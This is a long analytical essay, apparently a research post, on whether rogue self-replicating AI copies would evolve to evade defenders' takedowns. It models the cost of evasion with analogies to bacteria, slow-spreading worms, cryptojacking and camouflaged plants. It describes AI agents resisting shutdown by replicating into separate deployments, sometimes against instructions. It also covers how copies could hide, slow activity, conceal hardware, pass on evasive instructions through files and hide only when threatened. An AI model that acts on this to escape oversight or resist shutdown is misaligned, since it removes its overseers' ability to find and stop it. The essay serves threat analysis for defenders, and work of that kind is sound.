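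This kind of selection can also leave bacteria growing more slowly without the drug. In *Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic Persistence*, populations that evolved under repeated five-hour treatments grew considerably less than their ancestor in a drug-free medium, mainly because their growth rate had fallen.

Dormancy may protect an AI copy less than it protects a bacterial cell. A dormant cell escapes ampicillin because the drug attacks a process that happens during growth, but defenders against AI can look for things other than activity. If they searched disks for the files of a known model, they could find an idle copy as easily as a busy one.

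### Worms that spread slowly

The Slammer worm infected 75,000 computers in less than 15 minutes, according to *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms* (Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2006). Another worm, Atak, instead slowed its spread to avoid detection, according to *Self-disciplinary worms and countermeasures* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues).

Ganesh and colleagues modeled a worm's choice of speed as a game between the worm and a detector. The worm tries network addresses at random. Without a detector, its growth rate is proportional to the number of addresses it tries per second, as in the activity model. Many attempts fail, so a detector on each computer can count failed connections and cut the computer off if there are too many.

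They tested this by simulating each worm speed 40 times, using traffic from a corporate research site with about 500 machines. A quarter of the worm's attempts found a victim. At ten attempts a second, the detectors always stopped the worm before it infected a second computer. At one attempt a second they stopped it within half an hour in 85% of runs, and at one every ten seconds in 90%. At one attempt every 100 seconds they stopped it in only 40% of runs, and in the others it had infected an average of 34 computers.

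The slowest worm had a potential growth rate 99% lower than that of the worm that made one attempt a second, yet it spread much further. At least in simulation, this directly supports the earlier conclusion that strong takedown can favour evasion even when evasion greatly reduces potential growth. It also shows that removal was not proportional to speed in this case. If it had been, a population that shrank at high speed would have shrunk at low speed too.

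Defenders can remove the advantage of slowing down, however. Ganesh and colleagues worked out a detection rule that does this by permitting a few failed connections at first and then more only at a limited rate. The faster a worm spreads, the sooner it uses up this allowance, so fast and slow worms grow equally fast overall. A worm slow enough never to exceed the allowance grows no faster than the others.

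A practical version of this rule allows at most twice the growth rate of the ideal one. Ganesh and colleagues calculate that if fewer than 4% of addresses are vulnerable, a worm would need more than a day to grow tenfold, which would give people time to distribute a fix. These results apply to worms that choose addresses at random and keep a constant speed. An AI agent that studies its targets might make far fewer failed connections for each machine it infects.

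Li and Stafford, in *Detecting Smart, Self-Propagating Internet Worms*, measured how much speed a worm must give up to have at most a 10% chance of detection in an hour. They added simulated worm traffic to recordings from four real networks, with a maximum of ten connection attempts a second. The worm could evade the weakest detector while running at that maximum. To evade another detector, it had to slow to about 1.3 attempts a second, a reduction of 87%. To evade the strictest, which Li and Stafford had designed, it had to slow to between 0.01 and 0.05 attempts a second on three of the four networks, a reduction of at least 99.5%.

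Those percentages depend on the arbitrary maximum of ten attempts a second, and would be smaller for a normally slower worm. The differences between detectors are more informative. A stricter detector favours slower worms, and keeping its settings secret can matter too. On the fourth network, which was wireless, worms that had the strictest detector's settings could make up to 0.44 attempts a second, while those without them were limited to 0.02.

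### Mining at a quarter of full power

Worms illustrate how much growth a program gives up by spreading slowly, but a rogue AI must also use a computer's processor to think. Illicit cryptocurrency mining is a closer comparison for this use of the processor. Criminals install software that performs calculations on other people's machines, and they collect the proceeds. Software that uses half as much processing power earns about half as much.

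*A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) found that most of the mining scripts it examined on websites used about 25% of a visitor's processor, although the standard software used all of it by default. The scripts' operators therefore gave up about three-quarters of the mining they could have done while each visitor stayed on the page. This level would be low enough to escape most visitors' attention, though some operators may also have thought it a fairer use of other people's computers.

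How much protection reduced activity gives depends on what the detector measures. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two detectors on mining software running at different levels of processor use. One detector looked at patterns of processor use, and the other at system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine missed miners and false alarms into one number, where 100% is perfect.

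| Processor use | Detector based on processor use | CryptoGuard, based on system calls |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 33% | 98% |
| 25% | 33% | 98% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 75% | 98% | 98% |

Against the first detector, a miner that went from 50% to 25% would lose half its income and become much harder to identify. Going down to 12.5% would halve its income again without making it any harder to identify. Against the second detector, slowing down would not help. Neither pattern looks like the straight line or the smooth curve in the activity model.

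These scores measure how well a detector identifies a miner in a test. A miner on an unmonitored machine may last much longer. Park and colleagues mention WatchDog, a mining operation that ran undetected for two years.

The shape of the detection curve for rogue AI is unknown. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems outside human control. When they published it that June, they knew of no confirmed case on which to test their methods. They think the most reliable place to look is traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. A copy that depended on one of these companies would send it more traffic the more it reasoned, so doing less might well make the copy harder to find.

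A copy that runs its own weights would leave fewer traces outside its machine, but it would still leave some signs of its presence even if it did very little. For example, a model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about 54 gigabytes of memory whenever it is loaded. The experts in the study also considered the timing of a system's activity a poor clue and the content of its output a better one. If they are right, a copy may gain less from slowing down than the square curve suggests.

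The share of growth lost could also be higher than 1 − a. A criminal can afford to mine slowly because somebody else pays for the machine and the electricity. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* reports that mining on a service with 11,000 parked domains (registered web addresses with no real site) earned $7.69 in three months. A rogue copy that rented its own machine would pay the same rent however little it worked. If rent took half of what it could earn at full activity, cutting activity by a quarter would halve the money left for new copies, and cutting it by half would leave nothing.

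### Copies that aim to last

A copy may not need to multiply at all. If it aims to stay in place or finish a long task, it gives up nothing by growing slowly. Some malware fits this description. Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015), in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, give the example of Regin, which operated from at least 2008 but was not discovered until 2014.

The Stuxnet worm, which attacked software controlling centrifuges, shows how spreading faster can raise the risk of detection. Its designers worried that it had not spread far enough, so they released a second version that spread in faster, riskier ways. Defenders discovered the worm after it had spread beyond its target area.

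Eshghi and colleagues also modelled an attacker who can release two versions of a worm and wants to do as much damage as possible while attracting little notice. The visible version spreads from every machine it infects, while the invisible version infects machines but does not spread from them. In every case they studied, the best plan was to release only the visible version until a certain time and only the invisible version after that.

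This plan depends on an attacker who keeps releasing the silent version, which makes no copies and so could never become common by itself. Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, so *Integrative biology of persister cell formation* defines a genotype's long-term fitness as its average growth rate over a period, with deaths included. By this measure, a thousand idle copies that survive for years have a fitness of zero. The descendants of one fully active copy, growing at the table's net rate of 0.031 a day, would match their number in about 220 days.

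Idle copies also cannot replace their losses. If turnover removed 1% of them a day, their number would halve every 69 days. A copy that aims only to last may survive for a long time, but such copies will make up a shrinking share of any population in which others are multiplying.

The danger to people may depend little on that share. In the table, a copy at 10% activity lasts 500 days on average and does ten times as much work as a fully active copy before defenders remove it. Selection favours 58% activity, but a copy with a long, harmful task would get more done at 10%. Copies that replicate faster would outnumber it but might not interfere with its work. One very capable copy could also do more harm than thousands of weak ones.

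Survivors that grow slowly can also matter later. *Bacterial Persistence Modulates the Speed, Magnitude, and Onset of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution* combined models with data from evolving *E. coli*. It found that high levels of persistence kept the drug from wiping out mutations that gave slight resistance, so those mutations could slowly become established. Similarly, a quiet AI copy that lasted a year might still be there when a more capable open-weight model was released, and could install it.

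## Concealment and disguise: one-off costs and running costs

A rogue copy could work at full speed and still stay hidden by running where defenders rarely look, such as on computers that nobody monitors. Hiding where a copy runs is *concealment*, and it restricts which machines the copy can use. A copy could also use *disguise*, running in plain view but looking like something else, perhaps an ordinary business program, which restricts how it can behave.

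Somebody has to design the method of hiding, but only once. After that, every copy may have to use computing power to stay hidden, turn down machines or income that would expose it, and take extra steps that can go wrong. These running costs count towards c, the cost of evasion, but the design work does not.

### The case that hiding is nearly free

Software copies perfectly, so every copy that inherits a design shares the cost of producing it. If the design takes F days of one copy's work and N copies use it, each copy's share is F/N days. If F is 180, the share is a little over four hours for a thousand copies and about 16 seconds for a million. It could be even smaller if a person had already written suitable software for some other purpose.

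Design work can still delay the evasive variant and give detectable copies a head start. If copies double every three days and nobody removes any, a thirty-day delay leaves the evasive variant about a thousand times rarer than the detectable one. If hiding has no running cost, the takedown in the earlier example, which began with the same ratio, would cancel this head start in 38 days. Without takedown, the ratio would stay constant.

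A one-off cost therefore cannot make evasive copies decline when takedown eases. To measure the running costs alone, researchers repeating the Toronto worm experiment could give the worm finished concealment software and start timing only when it begins to spread.

The argument works best for a disguise that consists of a fixed set of files. It works less well for concealment, because copying a program does not create more unmonitored computers for it to run on.

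### Costs that every copy pays again

The best machines for running AI are often poor places for a copy to hide. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an AI system in a data centre is relatively straightforward to shut down, but one that has spread across personal computers would be much harder to stop. A copy that avoids data centres gives up most of the available computing power, and so does every copy descended from it.

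The evasive variant's growth rate may fall by much less than its choice of machines. When machines are plentiful, rejecting one wastes only the time spent examining it. Suppose a copy needs an hour to examine a machine and another 48 to take it over and set up a new copy. If it accepts every machine, the population doubles every 49 hours. If it accepts one in ten, it examines ten on average for each one it takes over, and the doubling time rises to 58 hours. Growth is about 16% slower, even though 90% of machines are ruled out. The larger effect comes later, when the evasive variant runs out of acceptable machines at a tenth of the size the detectable variant could reach.

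This cost may also shrink over time. Barnett expects AI chips to become more widely dispersed, at least in absolute numbers, unless governments intervene.

Hiding could also reduce a copy's income. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and online work platforms, so that rogue AI systems cannot easily accumulate resources. If these checks shut out both evasive and detectable copies, they would slow both, lowering r and leaving c unchanged. They would raise c only if evasive copies avoided services that detectable copies still managed to use.

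A hidden copy may also have to use a slower connection. At 10 megabits a second, the 54 gigabytes of weights in a 27-billion-parameter model take 12 hours to transfer. Adding 12 hours to a doubling time of 49 hours slows growth by 20%. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte. Transferring that much at the same speed would take more than nine days and slow growth by over 80%.

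How much a copy loses to extra computation depends on what it would otherwise be doing. If it uses a tenth of its model's output to stay hidden, it has a tenth less for everything else. But the loss could be close to zero if the model would otherwise have been idle, for instance while it waited for files to transfer.

Extra steps also bring extra mistakes. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, the larger Qwen model gained full control of the target machine in 64% of runs, then had to hand over to a second agent that would do the copying. That agent found the model's files in only 26% of runs. More runs failed at this stage than at any other. The hand-over had nothing to do with hiding, but it shows how many runs can fail at a single awkward step. If hiding added five steps that each worked 95% of the time, about 23% of otherwise successful attempts would fail.

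The table combines these invented figures, assuming that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

| What hiding adds | Average hours per new copy | Cost of evasion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 0 |
| Turning down nine machines in ten | 58 | 0.16 |
| A slow connection | 61 | 0.20 |
| Five extra steps | 63 | 0.23 |
| All three | 90 | 0.46 |

In the earlier takedown example, evasive copies retreated faster than they had advanced only if c was nearly 0.4 or more. None of the three costs would reach that level alone, but together they would. The total could easily be lower in practice, because copies can retry failed attacks, as copies of the Toronto worm did. The table leaves out mistakes that expose a copy, because they raise its removal rate rather than c.

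### When hiding takes a larger model

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Air and colleagues credit it with defining AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so copies would not need a large data centre and could in principle occupy many small, scattered clusters of chips.

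An AI may need more ability to stay hidden on a machine than to get onto it. METR reported in May 2026 that AI agents at four leading companies could start small unauthorised deployments but were poor at hiding them from an investigation, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). If only a larger model can stay hidden, every evasive copy needs more hardware than a detectable one. Sharing doesn't reduce the extra hardware needed, because each new copy needs its own chips.

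Suppose the supply of chips that copies can rent or capture limits how fast they multiply, and an evasive copy needs m times as many chips as a detectable one. The evasive variant then grows at 1/m of the detectable variant's rate, so:

c = 1 − 1/m

If evasive copies need two chips instead of one, c is 0.5. A model with a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Air and colleagues used, so c is about 0.92 compared with a model that fits on one chip. The earlier calculation put the break-even value of c at 0.9 when takedown is strong enough to stop the detectable population from growing, so evasion might not be worthwhile even then.

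A larger model may also be better at breaking into machines or earning money. If it obtains chips g times as fast as the smaller model, the formula becomes c = 1 − g/m. A model that needs twice as many chips but obtains them twice as fast has no disadvantage. If it obtains them three times as fast, c is negative, and the evasive variant outgrows the detectable one even when nobody is removing copies.

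A newer model can be smaller and better at replicating. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B ran on one chip and replicated more often than a previous-generation model that was over four times as large and needed two chips. Between the same two generations, the 35-billion-parameter version went from no successes in 25 runs to four in 31. None of these runs required the model to hide.

### Small models catch up faster at some things than at others

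Larger tests find the same trend. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) describes the "densing law", which researchers at Tsinghua University fitted to 29 open models. A model's *capability density* is the smallest number of parameters that could match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The researchers found that this density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that pace, a 27-billion-parameter model could match today's 122-billion-parameter models in about seven months.

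*Small models, big threats* (2026) analysed scores from more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen over time. It warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests without making them much more capable. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested models on questions about professional cybersecurity qualifications and found that recent models with 14 to 32 billion parameters were highly competitive with much larger models from earlier generations. But progress was uneven, and Google's Gemma 3 models scored lower on average than its Gemma 2 models.

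The model size needed to store factual knowledge has not shrunk in the same way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models could recall, and found that recent small models recalled no more than older ones of the same size. Over a similar period, ability per parameter on reasoning tests had doubled roughly every 3.5 months. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that the best recent 13-billion-parameter models can score about 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test that demands broad knowledge.

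How large a model must be to hide may therefore depend on whether hiding mostly takes careful reasoning or broad knowledge of unfamiliar systems and organisations. Small models should soon reason well enough, but large models may keep their advantage in knowledge for longer. A small model could look up what it did not know, but this would take time and might attract attention.

The LessWrong discussion *algorithmic perfection* describes a best case in which the abilities needed for rogue replication increase with model size, so that even a 70-billion-parameter model falls far short. In the Palisade tests, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself onto weakly defended machines. This is evidence against the best case for that kind of copying, but the tests don't show whether such a model could stay hidden for months.

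Even if hiding soon takes a much smaller model, c will not necessarily fall, because copying will take a smaller model too. If both sizes halve together, an evasive copy still needs a model several times larger than a detectable one. But chips come in fixed sizes, so the difference in hardware can disappear once both models fit on a single chip. The table assumes that copying takes a 27-billion-parameter model today and hiding takes one four times as large. It also assumes that both sizes halve every 3.3 months, that each weight takes two bytes, and that every copy occupies at least one 80-gigabyte chip.

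| Months from now | Detectable copy | Evasive copy | Cost of evasion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 GB, 1 chip | 216 GB, 3 chips | 0.67 |
| 3.3 | 27 GB, 1 chip | 108 GB, 2 chips | 0.50 |
| 6.6 | 13.5 GB, 1 chip | 54 GB, 1 chip | 0 |

In this example, evasion no longer requires extra hardware after less than seven months, although the evasive model is still four times as large. Detectable copies would regain an advantage if several could share one chip, or if they could spread to home computers too small for an evasive copy. Zhou and Freeman's tests of household devices suggest that small machines could matter, though copies on them would run slowly.

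The densing law also describes how quickly small models reach a fixed score, but the ability needed to stay hidden could keep rising, because defenders will have better models too. If detection improves as fast as small models do, evasive copies might always need a large model.

### A plant that matches the rocks

Collectors and farmers have unintentionally run a much longer experiment on plants. *Fritillaria delavayi* is a small herb that grows on rocky slopes high in the mountains of south-western China. People have used its bulbs in traditional medicine for more than 2,000 years. A kilogram is worth about $480 and takes more than 3,500 bulbs. The plant's leaves are bright green in some places and grey or brown, like the surrounding rocks, in others.

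Niu, Stevens and Sun's *Commercial harvesting has driven the evolution of camouflage in an alpine plant* compares eight populations of the plant. The more heavily people had harvested a population, the more closely its leaves matched the rocks (the correlation between harvesting and the colour difference between leaves and rocks was −0.84). In an online game, 542 people searched for the plants in photographs and took longer to find the better-camouflaged ones. The researchers found almost no sign of animals eating the plant, so people are the most likely cause of the camouflage. However, the evidence is a correlation across a handful of sites, and animals that are now rare may have contributed in the past.

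The plant also illustrates the difference between concealment and disguise. On slopes where the bulbs lie deep under large, tightly stacked rocks, collectors take fewer plants and the leaves are generally greener. A plant that is hard to dig up gains less from being hard to see. Likewise, an AI variant on machines that defenders cannot easily reach may gain little from a disguise, so it may never need both protections.

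Niu and colleagues did not test whether camouflage has a cost. They recommend experiments on how plants of different colours fare when people harvest less, and the results would provide the equivalent of c. Science News' *These plants seem like they're trying to hide from people* mentions two possible costs: pollinators might have trouble finding camouflaged plants, and grey or brown leaves might be worse at photosynthesis. Either would be a running cost, because it would affect every camouflaged plant, however many others had inherited the same colour.

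Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pollinator shift ensures reproductive success in a camouflaged alpine plant*, tested whether camouflage reduces pollination. They studied four populations with yellow flowers and the only one they could find whose flowers match the rocks. Flowers covered with mesh bags to keep insects out produced no fruit, so a plant that insects overlooked would leave no seeds. Yet all the camouflaged flowers they followed under natural conditions produced fruit. In 2023, these flowers turned a smaller share of their ovules into seeds than flowers in one yellow population, but about the same share as flowers in the other three. In the yellow population that did better, only 12 of 17 flowers produced fruit.

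Bumblebees, which find flowers mainly by colour, never visited the camouflaged population. Flies did, probably guided by scent, and they came more often than insects visited two of the yellow populations. Similarly, an AI variant that avoided closely watched machines might find others that served it nearly as well. Counting only the machines it had given up would then overstate the cost of hiding.

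Huang and colleagues studied only one population of camouflaged flowers, so they could not separate the effect of colour from other differences between sites. They also measured seed production, which is only part of how fast a population grows. The nearest evidence on photosynthesis comes from *Corydalis*, another group of mountain plants, whose camouflage hides them from egg-laying butterflies. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Uncover Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Camouflage Leaf Coloration in Corydalis Hemidicentra* (2025) reports that earlier studies found camouflage improved survival without harming photosynthesis. Camouflage may therefore do these plants little harm, though nobody has compared how fast camouflaged and green *Fritillaria* populations grow once collecting stops.

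### A weed that looks like rice

Barnyard grass, a common weed in rice fields, usually has red stems and sprawls along the ground, but one form grows upright and has green stems, like rice. A 2019 genetic study by Ye and colleagues, described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, traced this form to the Yangtze River region about 1,000 years ago. Farmers there weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out, so over hundreds of generations the surviving weeds looked more and more like rice.

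Biologists call this *Vavilovian mimicry*, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. In *Vavilovian Mimicry*, McElroy says it requires a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed) and an "operator" that tells them apart, which may be a person, an animal or a machine. For a disguised AI copy, the model might be ordinary business software and the operator a detection program.

The form that looks like rice has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farmers rely on machines, so few people are in the fields pulling up weeds that look out of place.

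Its rarity there is weak evidence that mimicry is costly. If farmers do not remove weeds by appearance, looking like rice brings no advantage, so a rare mimic would stay rare even if it grew as well as other barnyard grass. Stronger evidence would come from fields where mimics were already common when hand weeding stopped. If they then declined relative to ordinary barnyard grass, that would suggest a running cost, provided nothing else favoured the ordinary form. Herbicides could confuse the comparison, since they do not kill plants according to appearance.

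Ye and colleagues compared the genomes of mimics and ordinary plants but did not settle whether mimicry has a cost. Longjiang Fan, who helped lead the study, asks in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* whether it does, and whether the weeds are now becoming less like rice. Fan's laboratory has grown more than 800 samples of barnyard grass in an experimental paddy to record how closely they resemble rice. Growing mimics and ordinary plants together for several seasons without weeding would show which form leaves more descendants when there is no weeding to escape.

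## Whether the cost lasts: inheritance, switching and redesign

Barnyard grass that looks like rice keeps that resemblance even when no one is weeding, and passes it on to its offspring. If the resemblance slows growth, it does so in every generation. The calculations so far treated evasive AI copies the same way, as a variant with a fixed disadvantage. But an AI copy consists of files that it can often read and edit. It might hide only when it notices a threat, or find a way to hide that hinders it less. Either change would leave detectable copies with less to exploit.

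### What a new copy inherits

Two copies of the same model can behave differently. One may have a prompt with instructions to work slowly, notes on which machines run security software, or a tool that disguises its traffic. Someone may also have *fine-tuned* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples so that its weights change. Selection can act on any of these differences only if later copies inherit them.

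| Where the difference lies | Does a new copy receive it? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | Yes, if the parent sends its own weights; no, if the new machine downloads the public version |
| Prompt and other instruction files | Yes, if the parent sends them |
| Memory | Only what the parent has saved to a file and sent |
| Tools and changes to the harness | Yes, if they belong to the files the parent copies |
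| The machine, its connection and its accounts | No |

Downloading open weights from a public site may be quicker and less suspicious than sending 54 gigabytes between two captured machines, but the new copy will lack any fine-tuning its parent had. It can therefore lose traits that depended on that fine-tuning. A copy doesn't inherit its parent's location either, although it can inherit a rule for choosing locations.

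Prompts alone can serve as the inherited material. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) evolved the prompts of agents and studied Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used a text file to move a trait from one model to another. They let agents built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, read posts on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Some agents responded by editing their own SOUL file, which describes an agent's character and values. The researchers gave the file edited by one model, MiniMax-M2.1, to three other models and tested whether hostile instructions on web pages could hijack those models.

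With the new file, the success rate of attacks fell from 53% to 33% on Qwen3-32B, from 23% to 13% on DeepSeek-V3.2, and only from 37% to 33% on a larger Qwen model. These percentages are consistent with a test of about thirty cases, so the last difference may be a single case. The file passed on a harmless trait, wariness, but the same kind of file could carry an instruction to hide.

Models differed in how readily they edited their files, and weaker ones read the posts but changed nothing. Agents whose original SOUL file strongly emphasized safety mostly left it unchanged, so an inherited instruction can also affect how much later copies vary. The agents recorded some of what they learned in logs, code and skill files instead, which would make it hard for a defender to tell which copies carried which traits.

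Inheritance of this kind will sometimes fail, because notes get lost and models do not always follow instructions. Suppose one in five new copies of the evasive variant fails to inherit the trait and behaves like a detectable copy. If hiding alone slows the evasive variant's growth by 10%, these failures raise the total slowdown to 28%. After a takedown, the variant would fall from equal numbers to one in a thousand in about 100 days, instead of the 299 in the earlier example.

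Errors in the other direction work against defenders. If one in a thousand new detectable copies becomes evasive by accident, and hiding again slows growth by 10%, evasive copies level off at about one for every hundred detectable copies (0.001 divided by 0.1). At that level, accidents add evasive copies as fast as slower growth reduces their share.

### Would rogue copies evolve?

Whether natural selection applies to AI is disputed. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it does, because AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. He concluded that selection would favour selfish AI.

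Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions are only a minimum. Dog breeding meets all three, yet it has produced many docile dogs because people decide which dogs reproduce. AI companies likewise decide which systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication and think it gives little reason to expect selfishness.

Their reply does not cover rogue copies, which reproduce without anyone's permission. Boudry and Friederich say that such systems would "go feral", like escaped livestock, and could then evolve by natural selection if they also had a source of variation. They class most computer viruses as a marginal case of selection because viruses multiply without mutating. If rogue copies always passed on the same files, takedowns could only select among the variants people had released, and could not produce an evasive variant where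 none existed.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, are more pessimistic. Their April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" distinguishes settings in which humans control reproduction from open ones in which nobody does. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their warning that when control over reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favours traits that allow escape from it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees with them about how close such a situation is, but accepts this point.

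In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited the Palisade tests, among others, in *Reply to Boudry* as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. They added that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed chatbot's apparent deception of people does not help it spread, so selection cannot build on it. That objection is fair for chatbots, but a rogue copy that fools a security team survives to make more copies, which inherit whatever fooled the team.

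So both sides expect selection to act on rogue copies that vary, but they differ more on what kind of evolution this would be. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less influence when lineages share improvements freely, or when an intelligent designer replaces whole parts at once, even if that designer is the AI itself. Müller and colleagues cite some of the same features, the inheritance of acquired traits and improvement by design, as reasons AI could evolve faster than living things.

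This sharing may matter more to the comparison with chemotherapy than the speed does. Adaptive therapy works only while drug-sensitive cells stay sensitive, but a detectable AI copy could become evasive by installing a disguise that an evasive copy had developed. Sparing detectable copies would then preserve copies that could later become evasive.

### Hiding only when threatened

Some animals grow defences only when they need them, which biologists call *inducible defences*. For example, young water fleas of the species *Daphnia pulex* grow small teeth on their necks only when the water carries chemicals from the midge larvae that eat them.

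A rogue copy that practices *conditional evasion* hides only when it perceives a threat, and later copies inherit the rule for when to hide. Persister bacteria are similar. As *From biofilm tolerance to antimicrobial resistance* notes, they survive a drug temporarily without genetic resistance, but mutant strains that produced unusually many persisters show that bacteria can inherit the tendency to enter that state.

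Let f be the share of time that a copy spends hiding, and s the share of growth it gives up all the time to watch for threats. Its average cost is then:

fc + s

Conditional evasion slows a copy's growth less than permanent hiding does when s < (1 − f)c, where s is the growth lost to watching, f is the fraction of time the copy hides, and c is the growth lost to permanent hiding. If watching reduces growth by 1% and permanent hiding reduces it by 10%, conditional evasion slows growth less for any copy that hides less than 90% of the time.

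The average understates the problem for defenders because it leaves out when the copy is at a disadvantage. Detectable copies can outgrow evasive ones only when takedown eases, which is when conditional copies stop hiding. After a takedown ends, a copy with a perfect alarm has only the 1% disadvantage from watching.

The table uses the same growth and removal rates as the earlier 44-day example. The faulty alarm misses the threat a quarter of the time during a takedown and makes the copy hide needlessly a tenth of the time afterwards.

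| Evasive variant | Days from 1 in 1,000 to equal numbers, with takedown | Days to fall back to 1 in 1,000, without takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Always hides | 44 | 299 |
| Hides under threat, perfect alarm | 45 | 2,990 |
| Hides under threat, faulty alarm | 60 | 1,495 |

Conditional copies spread almost as fast as permanent hiders during takedown, but they take eight years to retreat instead of ten months. Even with the faulty alarm, they take four years.

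Conditional evasion could also mislead researchers measuring c. If they released a conditional variant on a network with no signs of a threat, it would grow almost as fast as a detectable one, and they might conclude that evasion doesn't slow its growth. They would need to measure its growth when there are signs of a threat as well.

Animals with inducible defences face limits that would also apply to AI. An animal may respond to a harmless smell, or fail to recognise a predator that is new to it. It may also respond too late. A water flea has to moult before its new teeth appear, and a midge larva may catch it first.

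Waiting to hide could be a serious problem for a rogue copy. Defenders often work from stored records, so if a copy starts hiding today, its traffic from last week is already in the logs. A cloud company can close hundreds of accounts at once, before any of the copies using them notice anything. Repeatedly checking for security software can also put a copy at risk, because it looks suspicious.

Some kinds of evasion are also much easier to switch on than others. A copy can cut its activity within seconds, but moving from a busy data centre to an unmonitored office computer could take hours because it has to transfer its weights. If hiding requires a larger model, the copy would have to obtain more chips while defenders were taking machines away.

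A defence may also be impossible to switch off. The biologist Curtis Lively showed in the 1980s that a barnacle in the Gulf of California grows bent over if it meets a predatory snail when young. The bent form is harder for the snail to attack, but it grows more slowly and produces fewer eggs, and the barnacle can never straighten out. A rogue copy that fled to slow, obscure machines might similarly be stuck at a disadvantage, at least until it could move back.

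### Replication under threat of termination

Liu and colleagues also tested how AI agents react to being repeatedly shut down. Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. An automatic process kept reducing the number of running instances in the agent's *deployment*, a managed set of identical instances. If the agent started more instances there, the process would soon remove them too, so the agent had to create a separate deployment to escape.

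The researchers tested 21 model versions, mostly from 2024 to mid-2025. Fourteen of them started at least one new instance in 60% or more of their runs, but only seven set up a working separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 50%. Mistral Small 3.1 started new instances in every run but never set up a working separate deployment. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly asked for nine instances in the deployment that the process was shrinking.

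Threats therefore changed how some agents behaved. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the test in which scarce resources made some models replicate less, but the threat of shutdown could bring replication back even when the instructions prohibited it.

None of this involved hiding, however. In one successful run, the agent named its new deployment "replica-close-backup" and placed it in the same cluster, where an administrator could find it with a single command. Several models became more conspicuous under threat. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, tried to run more than three instances in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%. A rogue copy that reacted like this would be easier to find during a takedown than before it.

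The agents were also following instructions, which said that the service might lose instances and that they "must take appropriate measures" to keep it available. No agent had to break into a machine or transfer any weights, since one command could start a new instance from a stored image. So the experiment is evidence that models can notice a threat and respond to it, often badly. It doesn't measure the resources that watching for threats takes, or how well a copy could hide once it noticed one. Newer models would probably escape more often, since most of the failures came from poor planning.

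### Keeping resistance and losing its cost

The cost of a permanent trait can also shrink. A bacterium whose drug resistance slows its growth may acquire a second mutation, called a *compensatory mutation*, that restores the growth and leaves the resistance intact.

In 1997, Schrag, Perrot and Levin reported that two mutations that made *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin reduced its fitness by 14% and 18% per generation. Further mutations elsewhere in its DNA then made up for these losses. Because the bacteria had adapted to being resistant, putting the original, drug-sensitive version of the resistance gene back into them left them 4–30% less fit than the resistant ones, even without streptomycin.

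Once a population has adapted to a costly defence, a variant that only drops the defence may do worse than the others. A rogue copy might get into a similar position if it rebuilt its way of finding machines and earning money around staying hidden, because removing the disguise would then break things that depended on it. This would be worse for defenders than a cost of zero, which would only keep the evasive share from falling.

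Redesign can reduce some costs of evasion much more than others. In the earlier example of five extra steps that each worked 95% of the time, better tools that raised this to 99% would cut the cost from 0.23 to 0.05. But rewriting the tools will not speed up the slow connection at a good hiding place, and a copy that needs two chips where its rivals need one will still need two until somebody produces a smaller model that does the same work.

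The copies need not make every improvement themselves, because they could use better tools that people publish and take improvements from one another. Takedown might also prompt copies to redesign themselves more. *Cancer Evolvability Determines Therapy Outcomes* models tumours whose cells produce heritable variation faster under the stress of treatment, then slow down again as they become resistant. An AI that rewrote its own files whenever it lost contact with other copies would follow the same pattern.

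### Learning against selection

Bacteria have to wait for a useful mutation, but an AI could look for improvements. Lo and Zhao (2026) compare the speed of these processes in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, using a different model from their earlier one about penalties.

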